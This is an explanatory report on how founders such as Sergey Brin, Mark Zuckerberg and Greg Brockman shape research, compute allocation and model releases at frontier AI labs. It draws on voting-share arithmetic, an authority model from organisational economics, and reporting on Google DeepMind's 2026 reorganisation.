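# How founders' hands-on involvement affects research and releases at frontier AI companies

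## What founders do in AI companies and how a model reaches the public

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek. At most of them, the founders still have a say in how the company runs, but they differ in how closely they are involved in the work. Some approve a strategy and leave the models to their staff. Others write code, recruit researchers, argue over computing budgets or press for a release date. In this report, "hands-on involvement" means this second kind of work.

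Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who founded Google, stopped running it day to day in 2019 but kept voting control. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed Google's management. By the following summer, Brin was in the office three or four days a week helping to hire for Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Android Authority's *Google co-founder comes back to company to bolster its AI efforts* (2023), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Mark Zuckerberg took charge of AI at Meta in 2025. How much such a move can matter depends on which stages of making a model one person's decisions can affect.

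### From research bet to release

Work on a new model begins with researchers trying designs, data and training methods on small models. Someone then decides which of these to use in the next large one. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described the usual division of work in an interview, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Some people build the base model, some work on an incremental version of it, and some look for entirely new approaches. By his account, Meta put everything it had into Llama 3, its 2024 model, and "unwittingly killed the pipeline" behind it. As a result, Llama 4 came out in 2025 behind its rivals on reasoning (training a model to work through a problem before it answers) and on mixture of experts (a design that saves computing by using only part of the network for each piece of text).

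Bosworth was defending the team that Meta hired after that failure, so he had some reason to blame old priorities. But his account fits Google's experience. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer at Google DeepMind who said the lab had neglected coding in the summer of 2025. A year later, its models trailed on coding tests, and Google acknowledged that it needed to improve there. A leader who supports or neglects a line of research may not see the result for a year, which makes it hard to trace any one model's quality to whoever was in charge when it came out.

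Next comes compute allocation, the division of a company's limited AI chips among training runs, research projects and products. The arithmetic is unforgiving. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Doubling both the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on quadruples the computing power needed, and one large training run uses capacity that could have gone to many small experiments. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave the shortage of computing power as one reason for merging Google's two AI research groups in 2023. He said that even Google didn't have enough for two frontier projects, in an interview reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page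 and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Competition continued after the merger. Google's cloud business and DeepMind were still at odds over chips in 2026, according to one source in the Reuters report *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). Someone has to settle such disputes, because nobody can prove beforehand which project will pay off, and a founder is an obvious candidate. One other source told Cai that Brin had used his standing to steer resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement.

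Companies must decide early whether to buy the chips they will later divide. In *Muse Wonder*, a podcast (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta was preparing to commit "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before its leaders had seen the models the money was for. He was speaking loosely, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) gives firmer figures for Meta's capital spending, with $72.2 billion in 2025 and an expected $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

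Then the lab starts the main training run, or pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text and other data. This can take months on many thousands of chips. GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm, summarized a DeepMind researcher's talk in *How AI Gets Smart*, which puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that the biggest leaps in capability often come from pre-training. Yet a senior person has fairly little to decide during the run. Engineers have already fixed the design and spend the time watching the error rate and repairing faults. A leader can order the run, enlarge it or stop it. In the interview Lichtenberg reports, Hassabis said Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", but a founder who writes code adds one engineer to a very large team. If founders have a big effect on a model, it is probably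 through what they get other people to do.

Founders' taste can have more influence on the later training, often called post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. Staff show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The model learns skills such as coding and tool use at this stage, as well as its manner, including which requests it refuses. Brin has intervened on that last point, telling hundreds of DeepMind employees to stop "building nanny products", as The Verge's *Google’s co-founder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* reports.

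Founders sometimes influence a product less deliberately. Zuckerberg mentioned on Cheeky Pint that he judges Meta's personal agent partly by how well it coaches him between rounds of mixed martial arts. Alexandr Wang, who leads the lab that builds the agent, replied that he had not known this counted as a test of the product but had now noted it.

Labs formally test models throughout development, and the results strongly influence the final decisions. They run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it more useful, so the DeepMind talk that GV summarises also emphasised private tests. People still have to decide how to respond to the results. By August 2026 Google had delayed its new flagship, the most capable model in its public line, by two months after internal tests showed it behind rivals in areas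 such as coding, two people told Cai. Google could have released the weaker model on time, and a founder with strong views about the competition might push for either choice.

Release review is a separate check on whether the model is safe enough for people outside the company to use. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around the model's safeguards. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set threshold. Senior people can decide how much time reviewers get and how strictly to judge a result close to a threshold.

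A company usually has to decide how to release a model as well as whether to release it. It can start with a small group of chosen users, or sell access through its own servers, where it can still change or withdraw the model. It can also publish the model's parameters, known as open weights, for anyone to download, which is practically impossible to undo. Another option is to release smaller models first. Nolan reports that Google did this in the summer of 2026, when it shipped three of its lighter Flash models while the flagship stayed in testing.

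A company's willingness to risk embarrassment depends partly on temperament. Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, and Brin conceded that the company had "messed up". Shibu reported in *Entrepreneur* that Brin still argued afterwards for releasing imperfect AI to the public with a fair warning and letting people experiment.

### Four positions

A founder who runs the company has the right to make all these decisions, but someone else may make many of them in practice. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, but much of the daily work has passed to his co-founder Greg Brockman, the company's president. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026 after the executive Fidji Simo left, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). By late August he was running the company day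 to day, according to The Verge, as cited in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). That month he also told the chief revenue officer that her time at OpenAI was ending, as The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports.

Brin, a Google founder, returned without an executive post. He sits on Alphabet's board, but Gemini's engineers do not report to him, though they seem to listen to him anyway. *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* (Fischer, 2026) cites eight current and former employees who told Business Insider that he is directly involved in technical and strategic decisions and works from a converted kitchenette at Google's headquarters. His position also leaves much of the management to others. In 2025, Brin called it a "luxury" to be deep in the technical details while "guys like Demis are minding the shop", eWeek reported.

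Zuckerberg is a controlling founder who took direct charge of the AI division. In 2025 he shifted his attention and Meta's money toward AI, but he gained no new powers because he was already chief executive. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that AI had been one of many bets at Meta until the disappointment of Llama 4, and that Zuckerberg then made it the foundation of the whole company and concentrated on getting chips and researchers.

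Hassabis founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He continued to lead it, but Google could widen or narrow his authority. On 5 August 2026 he stopped running it day to day and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. His deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The memos by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* present the move as Hassabis's own decision. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that it shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in California, which Google disputed. Two of Cai's sources said Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, which would be about three years before his title changed.

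The table lists the main founders as of December 2026. The information on Brin's and Page's board seats comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*. The last four rows give posts as of the dates shown and may not reflect later changes.

| Founder | Post | Type of involvement | Began or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin (Google) | Alphabet director, no executive post | Technical work and strategy on Gemini | Left daily work in 2019, back by 2023 |
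| Larry Page (Google) | Alphabet director | Strategic, by Hassabis's account | Hassabis spoke of it in February 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis (DeepMind) | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet | Advises on models and research | August 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Chief executive | Direct charge of AI | From April 2025 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Chief executive | Heads the company | 2019, with a few days' break in November 2023 |
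| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | President | Runs products and daily operations | July and August 2026 |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Chief executive | Runs the company | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Chief executive | Runs the company | 2021 |
| Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence) | Chief executive | Runs the company and its research | Co-founded it in 2024, chief executive from July 2025 |
| Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek) | Chief executive | Runs the company and takes part in research | 2023 |

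### "Founder mode"

Bosworth said that Zuckerberg "went founder mode", and apologised for the cliché. The phrase comes from *Founder Mode*, a September 2024 essay by Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator. Graham wrote it after hearing a talk by Brian Chesky, the chief executive and a co-founder of Airbnb. As Airbnb grew, people had advised Chesky to hire good managers and leave them room to work. He found the results disastrous, and looked instead to the way Steve Jobs had run Apple. In what Graham called manager mode, a chief executive gives each head of department a goal and doesn't get involved in how the department meets it. In founder mode, the chief executive bypasses the heads of department to deal directly with the people who do the work. Jobs held a yearly retreat for the hundred people he thought most important at Apple, whatever their rank. Graham admitted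 that nobody had yet worked out exactly what founder mode consisted of, and he expected some founders to use it as an excuse for not delegating.

That is close to the main objection, that "founder mode" is a flattering name for micromanagement. A founder cannot know every department as well as the person who runs it, and good managers do not stay long where someone keeps overruling them. Chesky has said he lost almost his entire executive team because of founder mode, according to a Fortune headline. Graham also bases his argument on founders who succeeded, and others must have run their companies the same way and failed. Still, his argument has some force at a company the size of Google. Quiroz-Gutierrez, again citing Business Insider, attributes Brin's growing influence partly to his ability to cut through bureaucracy at the 200,000-person company and secure resources for Gemini.

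Timing makes the idea hard to test at frontier labs. Brin came back after ChatGPT caught Google off guard, and Zuckerberg stepped in after Llama 4 disappointed. A company in that position will usually put more money and people into the problem whoever is in charge, so a better model a year later does not by itself prove that the founder made it better. A test has to compare what the lab did with what it would have done without the founder's involvement, including whether it would have researched different things and whether its models would have reached the public earlier or later.

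## Where founders' power comes from

Formal authority is the right to decide, and it comes from votes, a board seat or an executive post. Real authority is control over a decision in practice, whoever has the right to make it. Zuckerberg has both at Meta. Brin has a large block of votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but no executive post. How far his votes explain his influence depends on which decisions shareholders can make.

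### Ten votes a share

If every share carries one vote, a founder who keeps selling stock to pay for growth will eventually fall below half the votes, and the other shareholders can then outvote him. Dual-class shares prevent this by giving one class, usually the founders', more votes per share than the other.

Suppose a founder holds all the ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares. If s is the founder's fraction of all the shares, the founder has a majority when

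10s > 1 − s, which means s > 1/11, or about 9.1%

With 10% of the shares, the founder would have about 53% of the votes.

Shares with no votes at all lower the bar further. If a fraction n of the company's shares are non-voting, the other shareholders have only 1 − n − s votes between them, and the condition becomes

s > (1 − n)/11

Alphabet has all three kinds. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Alphabet's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists 5,438 million Class C shares. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their yearly vote, lists about 5,824 million Class A and 836 million Class B shares as of April 2026. About 45% of the company's shares therefore have no vote, and a founder who held all the Class B shares would have a majority of the votes even if those shares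 were only 5% of the total. Class B shares make up 6.9% of the total and carry 58.9% of the votes.

Class C stock carries no votes, so Alphabet can also issue it without diluting the founders' voting power. The company pays its directors and senior executives partly in Class C stock, and in 2026 it asked shareholders to approve another 200 million Class C shares for its stock plan. If every existing Class C share carried one vote, the founders' Class B shares would give them about 38% of the total instead of nearly 53%. They own some Class C shares, but not enough to make up the difference.

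The formulas assume that the founder owns every ten-vote share and that everyone votes. Early investors often keep some ten-vote shares, which raises the stake a founder needs, while shareholders who don't vote lower it. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, 92.19% of the voting power took part (Meta, 2026), so a shareholder with a little over 46% of all the votes would have had a majority of the votes present.

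### How many votes each founder has

| Founder | Company | Share of votes | Share of all stock | Majority alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Alphabet | 27.4% | At least 3.2% | No |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | 25.3% | About 5.9% | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | About 60.8% | About 13.5% | Yes |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | More than 82% | 48.4%, including options | Yes |

The voting figures for Page and Brin are as of 6 April 2026. Brin's share of the stock was calculated by adding his Class C holdings, from Alphabet's February filing *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), to his voting shares. The figure for Page counts only his Class B shares, so his real stake is probably larger. A shareholder proposal for equal voting rights puts the two founders' combined holding at less than 11%. The proposal is listed in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*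 by PRI, an investor network for responsible investment.

Brin controls Google only together with Page, though people often describe him as a controlling shareholder. If the two disagreed and everyone voted, Brin would need about 52% of the other shareholders' votes to win, and Page about 48%.

Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes without needing an ally. *Meta AGM Results*, by corpgov, puts his votes at about 3,419 million, a figure taken from Meta's proxy statement. That is 60.8% of all votes, based on the share totals in Meta's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The estimate of his economic stake assumes that nearly all of his votes come from shares with ten votes each. His majority lets him block proposals that most other votes support. At the AGM, a proposal on Meta's dual-class structure got 26.5% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, more than three-quarters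 of the other votes must have been in favour.

Musk now holds his votes at xAI through SpaceX, which bought the company in February 2026. He had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, projected that he would have 82.4% after the sale, and a Reuters report carried by WDEZ in August put his share at more than 82%. His economic stake is much larger than the other founders', at 48.4% on 30 June according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). That figure includes 350 million shares he could get by exercising stock options.

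SpaceX's rules also give Musk a protection that does not depend on his total votes. Holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, objected to this in a letter to the company, noting that the arrangement lasts as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026). Musk could therefore sell most of his stock and still choose most of the directors, provided he kept more than half of the remaining Class B shares. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and that he controls that vote.

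The dual-class arithmetic doesn't describe OpenAI or Anthropic, which have special governing bodies of their own.

### What votes can and cannot decide

Shareholders elect directors. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Shareholders can also remove directors without giving a reason, and they vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. The ballot at Alphabet's 2026 meeting covered ten directors, the auditor, the stock plan, an advisory vote on executives' pay and a number of shareholder proposals. It included no vote on how many chips to give Gemini or when to release the next model.

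The board appoints the chief executive, who gives managers their budgets, and the managers decide most of what researchers work on. A founder who is also chief executive, like Zuckerberg or Musk, can give orders at any level of management, and his shareholder votes protect him from a board that might want to stop him. A founder who has only votes can replace the company's leaders, but that is a drastic step and would not by itself change how chips are divided among projects.

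Brin's formal power extends slightly beyond his votes. He and Page are both directors and employees, each on a salary of $1 a year. They sit with Sundar Pichai on the board's three-person Executive Committee, which Page chairs and which acts on certain high-level business and strategic matters. This committee seems the best suited to influencing the company's models, but it held no meetings in 2025, when Brin was working on Gemini, so any influence he had on the models that year came by other means.

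Founders' voting power can still matter when no vote is held. Pichai knows that Page and Brin could together replace the board that employs him, so he has good reason to listen to them. This plausibly explains why a chief executive would take a founder's calls, but not why engineers several levels down would change their plans.

### Control through knowledge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces real authority to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more about the matter and wants roughly the same outcome, the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. An executive who approves every training run without understanding the alternatives has formal authority over the runs, while the researchers who design them have real authority.

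In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first, some of which would do harm. Here the superior can be a founder and the subordinate a researcher. Both study the projects. With probability E, the founder learns enough to choose her own favourite, whatever the researcher thinks. The researcher finds a good project with probability e, and the founder approves it if she has learned nothing herself. If neither finds a good project, nothing goes ahead.

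The researcher gets a personal benefit b when his own favourite goes ahead, such as a stronger reputation, new skills or simply the pleasure of seeing it built. Looking for good projects is hard work, and a simple way to represent that is a cost of ce²/2, where a higher c means that effort is more expensive. He chooses e to maximise

(1 − E)eb − ce²/2

The first part is his benefit multiplied by the chance that he has found a project and the founder has not. (He may also gain something from the founder's choice, but that doesn't depend on his effort, so it drops out.) He stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, at (1 − E)b = ce. His effort is therefore

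e = (1 − E)b/c

The more often the founder decides for herself, the less often the researcher's work affects the outcome, and the less of it he does.

With b = 0.8 and c = 1, raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 reduces e from 0.72 to 0.32. The chance that at least one of the founder and the researcher finds a good project, 1 − (1 − E)(1 − e), falls slightly, from 0.748 to 0.728. The founder is now six times as likely to find one, but the researcher's reduced effort more than cancels the gain.

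The table gives results for a wider range of E. The last column is for the case where the researcher and the founder have the same favourite half the time.

| Chance the founder finds a good project (E) | Researcher's effort (e) | Chance that either finds one | Chance the founder gets her favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.748 | 0.424 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.531 |
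| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.728 | 0.664 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.832 | 0.816 |

These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual lab. The fall between E = 0.1 and E = 0.6 also depends on the endpoint chosen. At E = 0.65, the chance that either the founder or the researcher finds a good project is back to 0.748, and it keeps rising as E increases. The company does worst at E = 0.375, where the founder is involved enough to discourage the researcher but does not know enough to replace him.

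The founder's own results improve with each row of the table, so she could sincerely believe that her involvement was helping even as the company found fewer good projects. She too would be worse off at 0.6 than at 0.1 only if her favourite and the researcher's were the same more than about 96% of the time. The table doesn't count the time her involvement takes, which would make heavy involvement somewhat less attractive to her.

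### What would reverse the result

The result changes if the founder brings resources as well as opinions. Suppose her interest in a project gets the researcher more chips and quicker approvals, making his effort half as hard (c = 0.5). With E still at 0.6, his effort rises to 0.64 and the chance that either of them finds a good project rises to 0.856, well above its starting level. Aghion and Tirole do not consider this case, but it is close to what supporters of Brin's return say he does for Gemini. At a lab short of computing power, the added resources could easily matter more than the discouragement.

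Pay can also weaken the effect. In an extension of the model, Aghion and Tirole let the subordinate earn more when a project succeeds. He then works harder, and if the reward is large enough, he proposes the project the superior would have chosen. The superior then has less reason to check his work and overrules him less often. Many AI researchers own stock in their employer, which should have some of this effect, although one researcher's work may hardly change the value of a very large company.

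In other cases, closer supervision makes people work better. If both sides know beforehand what counts as bad behaviour, as with embezzlement, more checking reduces it. At an AI lab, a founder who checks whether a team ran the required safety tests is enforcing a known standard, and the team has good reason to run them. But nobody knows the right design for the next model yet, and the company depends on researchers' willingness to look for it, so the same founder might improve the testing and harm the research.

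How well the founder knows the subject also matters. Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to keep control of activities she knows well from experience, where a subordinate's initiative adds little. They make a similar prediction for changes that copy other firms, since a superior can learn from those firms, though they describe the evidence for this as weak. By that reasoning, a founder's direct control should do less harm at a lab that is catching up than at one looking for something new. When Google set out to improve its coding models in 2026, its rivals had already shown that the work was worth doing, so Brin did not need a researcher's private knowledge to see where the effort should go.

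### What gives staff their authority back

A superior who supervises too many people learns little about what each is doing and ends up approving their proposals. Aghion and Tirole argue that a well-run company should always leave its superiors somewhat overloaded, because a busy superior's promise not to interfere is more credible than that of one with spare time. This suggests that a chief executive with a dozen departments may interfere less with any one of them than a founder who has no department to run. Brin can focus on Gemini, while Pichai must divide his time among Search, YouTube, the cloud business and everything else.

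Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week spent investigating a proposal is a week of lost sales, so the superior checks it quickly or not at all. Leading models now stay ahead for only a few months, so the researchers who prepare proposals should have a lot of real authority.

But this applies to superiors who start investigating only after a proposal arrives. Aghion and Tirole point out that company directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report usually have to accept it. A founder who has followed the work from the beginning knows the alternatives when a decision is due, and can overrule the team without causing a delay. This may be the strongest reason for a founder to do technical work, since writing code keeps him informed early enough to object, even if the code hardly changes the model.

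A superior can also build a reputation for overruling staff only on important matters, which leaves them free to take the initiative on others. That reputation takes time to earn and can probably be lost quickly. Staff whose goals differ from the founder's have reason to withhold information she might use to overrule them. If they trust her to choose something acceptable to them, they may be more willing to tell her what they know than if they had the final say themselves.

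### Influence without a post

The model covers authority that comes from knowing more, and a founder's technical standing is the clearest example. Researchers will accept a correction from someone whose judgement they respect, even if that person could not discipline them for ignoring it. Founders can also lose this source of power most easily, since several years away from a fast-moving subject will leave anyone out of date. Technical standing can sustain a founder's authority even without votes. Hassabis led DeepMind inside Google for twelve years, yet he does not appear among the holders of more than 5% of either class of Alphabet's voting stock.

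Google's chief executive, Pichai, settles disputes over chips, so access to him matters a great deal. An ordinary researcher has to persuade several layers of managers before a request reaches him. Brin sits with him on a board that met eight times in 2025, and can presumably talk to him at any time. A project that interests Brin can therefore reach Pichai without going through managers who might have turned it down.

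A founder can also support one manager against another. In 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu the additional post of chief AI architect and asked him to put Gemini into products across the company. Four people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in shaping Gemini over the following months, while some other leaders at DeepMind lost influence. One of the four said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google would not discuss Brin's involvement, but a spokesperson said that Kavukcuoglu would now have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Pichai had his own reasons to want someone more commercially minded in charge, so a single source is not enough to conclude that Brin's support decided the outcome. If that source is right, though, Brin has helped choose who holds formal authority that he lacks himself.

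Staff can also use a founder's influence for their own purposes, perhaps without the founder noticing. Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates with several superiors can sometimes play them off against each other. For example, an engineer whose manager has rejected an idea might take it to Brin and come back with an approval that the manager would find awkward to overrule.

Finally, staff may do what a founder wants because they expect him to get his way in the end. Cai's source on Brin's role in allocating resources called this his "implicit power" as a co-founder. The expectation can be self-fulfilling, because managers who all believe the others will side with the founder see no point in resisting alone. The founder's votes and memories of arguments he won help create this expectation.

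This makes real authority hard to measure from outside, and often from inside. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a founder overrules people misses every proposal that staff never made because they knew it would fail. A founder who overrules no one might have no influence, or so much that staff propose only what the founder will accept. They suggest asking staff directly, looking at who benefits from the decisions, or finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. At an AI lab, the last test could involve seeing whom researchers go to when they need more chips.

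## Google: Sergey Brin's return and the Gemini models

Brin stepped down as president of Alphabet, his last executive post, in 2019. He planned to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés, but the pandemic soon closed them. In December 2025 he told students at Stanford that he had felt himself "spiraling" and "kind of not being sharp" (Fortune, 2025). When Google began letting small numbers of employees back into its offices, he went in too and started work on what became Gemini.

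That account leaves out ChatGPT, which most retellings treat as the reason for his return. The order of events matters for judging his effect, because if ChatGPT's release brought Brin back, his contribution is hard to separate from everything else Google did in response. The timing owes less to ChatGPT if he came back because retirement didn't suit him. Fortune (2026) dates the reopening of Google's headquarters to 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but some employees had gone back before then. Brin probably started coming back for his own reasons, then found urgent work to do because of the alarm over ChatGPT.

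Google's managers declared a "code red" in late 2022 because they feared for the search business, Nolan recounts. Brin traces the trouble to Google's handling of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper. He said at Stanford that Google had "under-invested" in the idea afterwards, in remarks quoted by the AI education company SmarterX. Brin was president of Alphabet for the first two years after the paper, so his criticism also applies to his own record.

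Hassabis took charge of the combined lab when Google merged its research groups in 2023, and he started Gemini. In February 2026 he said it had "been fantastic" to see the founders involved again, and that they had helped secure the resources that large training runs needed. The founders are directors who together control Alphabet, so he was unlikely to criticize them. But his remark about resources is specific, and it agrees with what one of Cai's sources said about Brin six months later.

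### The image generator and Noam Shazeer

Brin spoke publicly about Gemini in March 2024, soon after its image generator embarrassed Google, as Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on* (2024) reported. He blamed the failure mainly on a lack of thorough testing. By the end of the year he was defending the release of imperfect AI with a warning, although his explanation of the failure would seem to call for more testing and later launches. The two positions are compatible if he thought the pictures did more harm because Google had not warned people to expect mistakes. Still, they show that a founder close to the work may draw a different lesson from a failure than the staff who have to prevent the next one.

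In August 2024 Google brought back Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the transformer paper. He had left in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI, partly out of frustration that Google would not release a chatbot he had built. Google rehired him through a deal to license Character.AI's technology and made him one of Gemini's leaders. Press reports credited Brin with helping to persuade him, though this is one of the less well documented parts of the story. The reports are plausible because a researcher whose managers had blocked his work would want an assurance from someone those managers could not easily overrule, and Brin was one of the few people who could give it.

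In June 2026 Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI. The same week, John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Employees who spoke to Nolan blamed rivals' offers, the chance to own stock in a company about to go public, and frustration at being behind. A founder can do something about the frustration, but he cannot offer that kind of stock because Alphabet is already public.

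### Gemini 3 and the neglect of coding

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It added the model to Search the same day, the first time it had done so with a new version of Gemini, as Fortune (2025) reported from a press preview. Such a launch needs close cooperation between the people who build the model and the people who run Search, Google's most valuable product. Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect earlier in the year to bring about that kind of cooperation, so the quick arrival in Search is at least as much Kavukcuoglu's achievement as Brin's.

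According to Nolan, Gemini 3 outperformed every rival, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told her that for "a brief moment" a Google model had been the smartest in the world. OpenAI's recent releases had made this easier. Many observers had found GPT-5, its major release of August 2025, underwhelming, and OpenAI had followed it with only a modest update by the time Gemini 3 arrived. Rankings depend partly on how rivals are doing, which is a reason not to read too much into Google taking the lead in November or losing it a few months later.

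The loss began the previous summer. An engineer Nolan interviewed said Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Coding turned out to matter to many people besides programmers. Anthropic used the technology behind its programming tool to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for office workers. The engineer said labs take months to notice this kind of mistake, and by then trying to catch up "becomes political".

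Brin was at Google throughout, and that same year he described himself as deep in the technical details of Gemini. Either he shared the company's priorities that summer, or he disagreed and could not change them. Neither possibility supports the claim that a founder close to the work sees what managers miss. In his defence, nobody had yet shown how valuable coding agents would become to ordinary users.

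### What Brin is said to have changed

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a powerful new model, and Google was behind again. Two people told Cai that Brin had told key staff to go all in on Gemini, and at a staff meeting in April he pressed the lab to move faster. Coding was a large part of this push. Penchan, a personal website and so a weak source, describes a 2026 memo in which Brin admitted that Google had fallen behind Anthropic's Claude and called for an elite team to catch up. Cai notes that other outlets had already reported a coding push by Brin, which supports the general story but not the memo's details.

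Brin's reported effort to steer computing power toward recursive self-improvement is closely related to the work on better coding. AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so a model that programs badly cannot do much of the work of improving its successor. Chips used to improve coding therefore help customers now and automated research later. But the aims can conflict, since an experiment in which models try to do research takes chips away from the team finishing the next release. Cai's source gave no figure for how much computing power moved. It could have been enough for a handful of experiments or a sizeable part of the computing budget, with very different effects on Gemini.

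Brin's public remarks that summer had a different focus. At an open question session in June, he described the physical world as the missing piece of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Liang (2026), in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, writes that a debate over the definition of AGI was emerging and could affect the field's direction. Someone can hold Brin's view of AGI and still want better coding first. But a manager deciding what to ask for is in an awkward position if the founder urges everyone to concentrate on one thing while publicly showing enthusiasm for another.

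The most visible change was where people sat. Business Insider reported in September 2026 that Brin has a desk among senior members of the Gemini team in a converted kitchen area of Gradient Canopy, a Google building in Mountain View. According to Fischer's summary of that report, Kavukcuoglu works there too, and Google moved teams working on Gemini's coding ability close by. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises an earlier Financial Times article, based on interviews with a dozen people who knew the company, that described Kavukcuoglu leading Gemini from a desk next to Brin's.

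Desk placement could help a founder without a post affect a model. Brin can hear about an experiment before anyone has written a proposal, when changing course is still easy. Kavukcuoglu can find out whether Brin objects to something without calling a meeting. The arrangement also makes it nearly impossible to tell which man made a decision. If they talk every day and Kavukcuoglu then gives more chips to coding, the people who receive the chips may not know whose idea it was.

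The evidence for each claim about Brin differs a good deal in strength.

| Claim | Reported by | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| He urged key staff to go all in on Gemini | Cai | Two people |
| He steered computing power toward recursive self-improvement | Cai | One person |
| He backed Kavukcuoglu | Cai | One person |
| He takes part in technical and strategic decisions | Fischer, from Business Insider | Eight current and former employees |
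| Kavukcuoglu works beside him | Fischer and OODA Loop | Two news organisations, each with its own interviews |
| He is "incredibly hands-on" | Nolan | One engineer |

Eight people spoke to Business Insider, but they did not necessarily all confirm every detail. Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about what Brin had been doing and would not make him available for an interview. The claims that he is present and involved are well supported, but the two that matter most for the direction of the research, about computing power and about Kavukcuoglu, each depend on one person's account.

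### The August 2026 reorganisation

Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chair on 5 August 2026, one of several changes that day. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le are joining him, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google is investing in the company and will supply its computing power.

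Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the moves by Hassabis and Dean were not connected. Their motives may well have been separate, but within about two months Gemini had lost three people with enough standing to argue with Kavukcuoglu over its direction: Dean and Vinyals, its original technical co-leads, and Shazeer, a later co-lead who had left in June.

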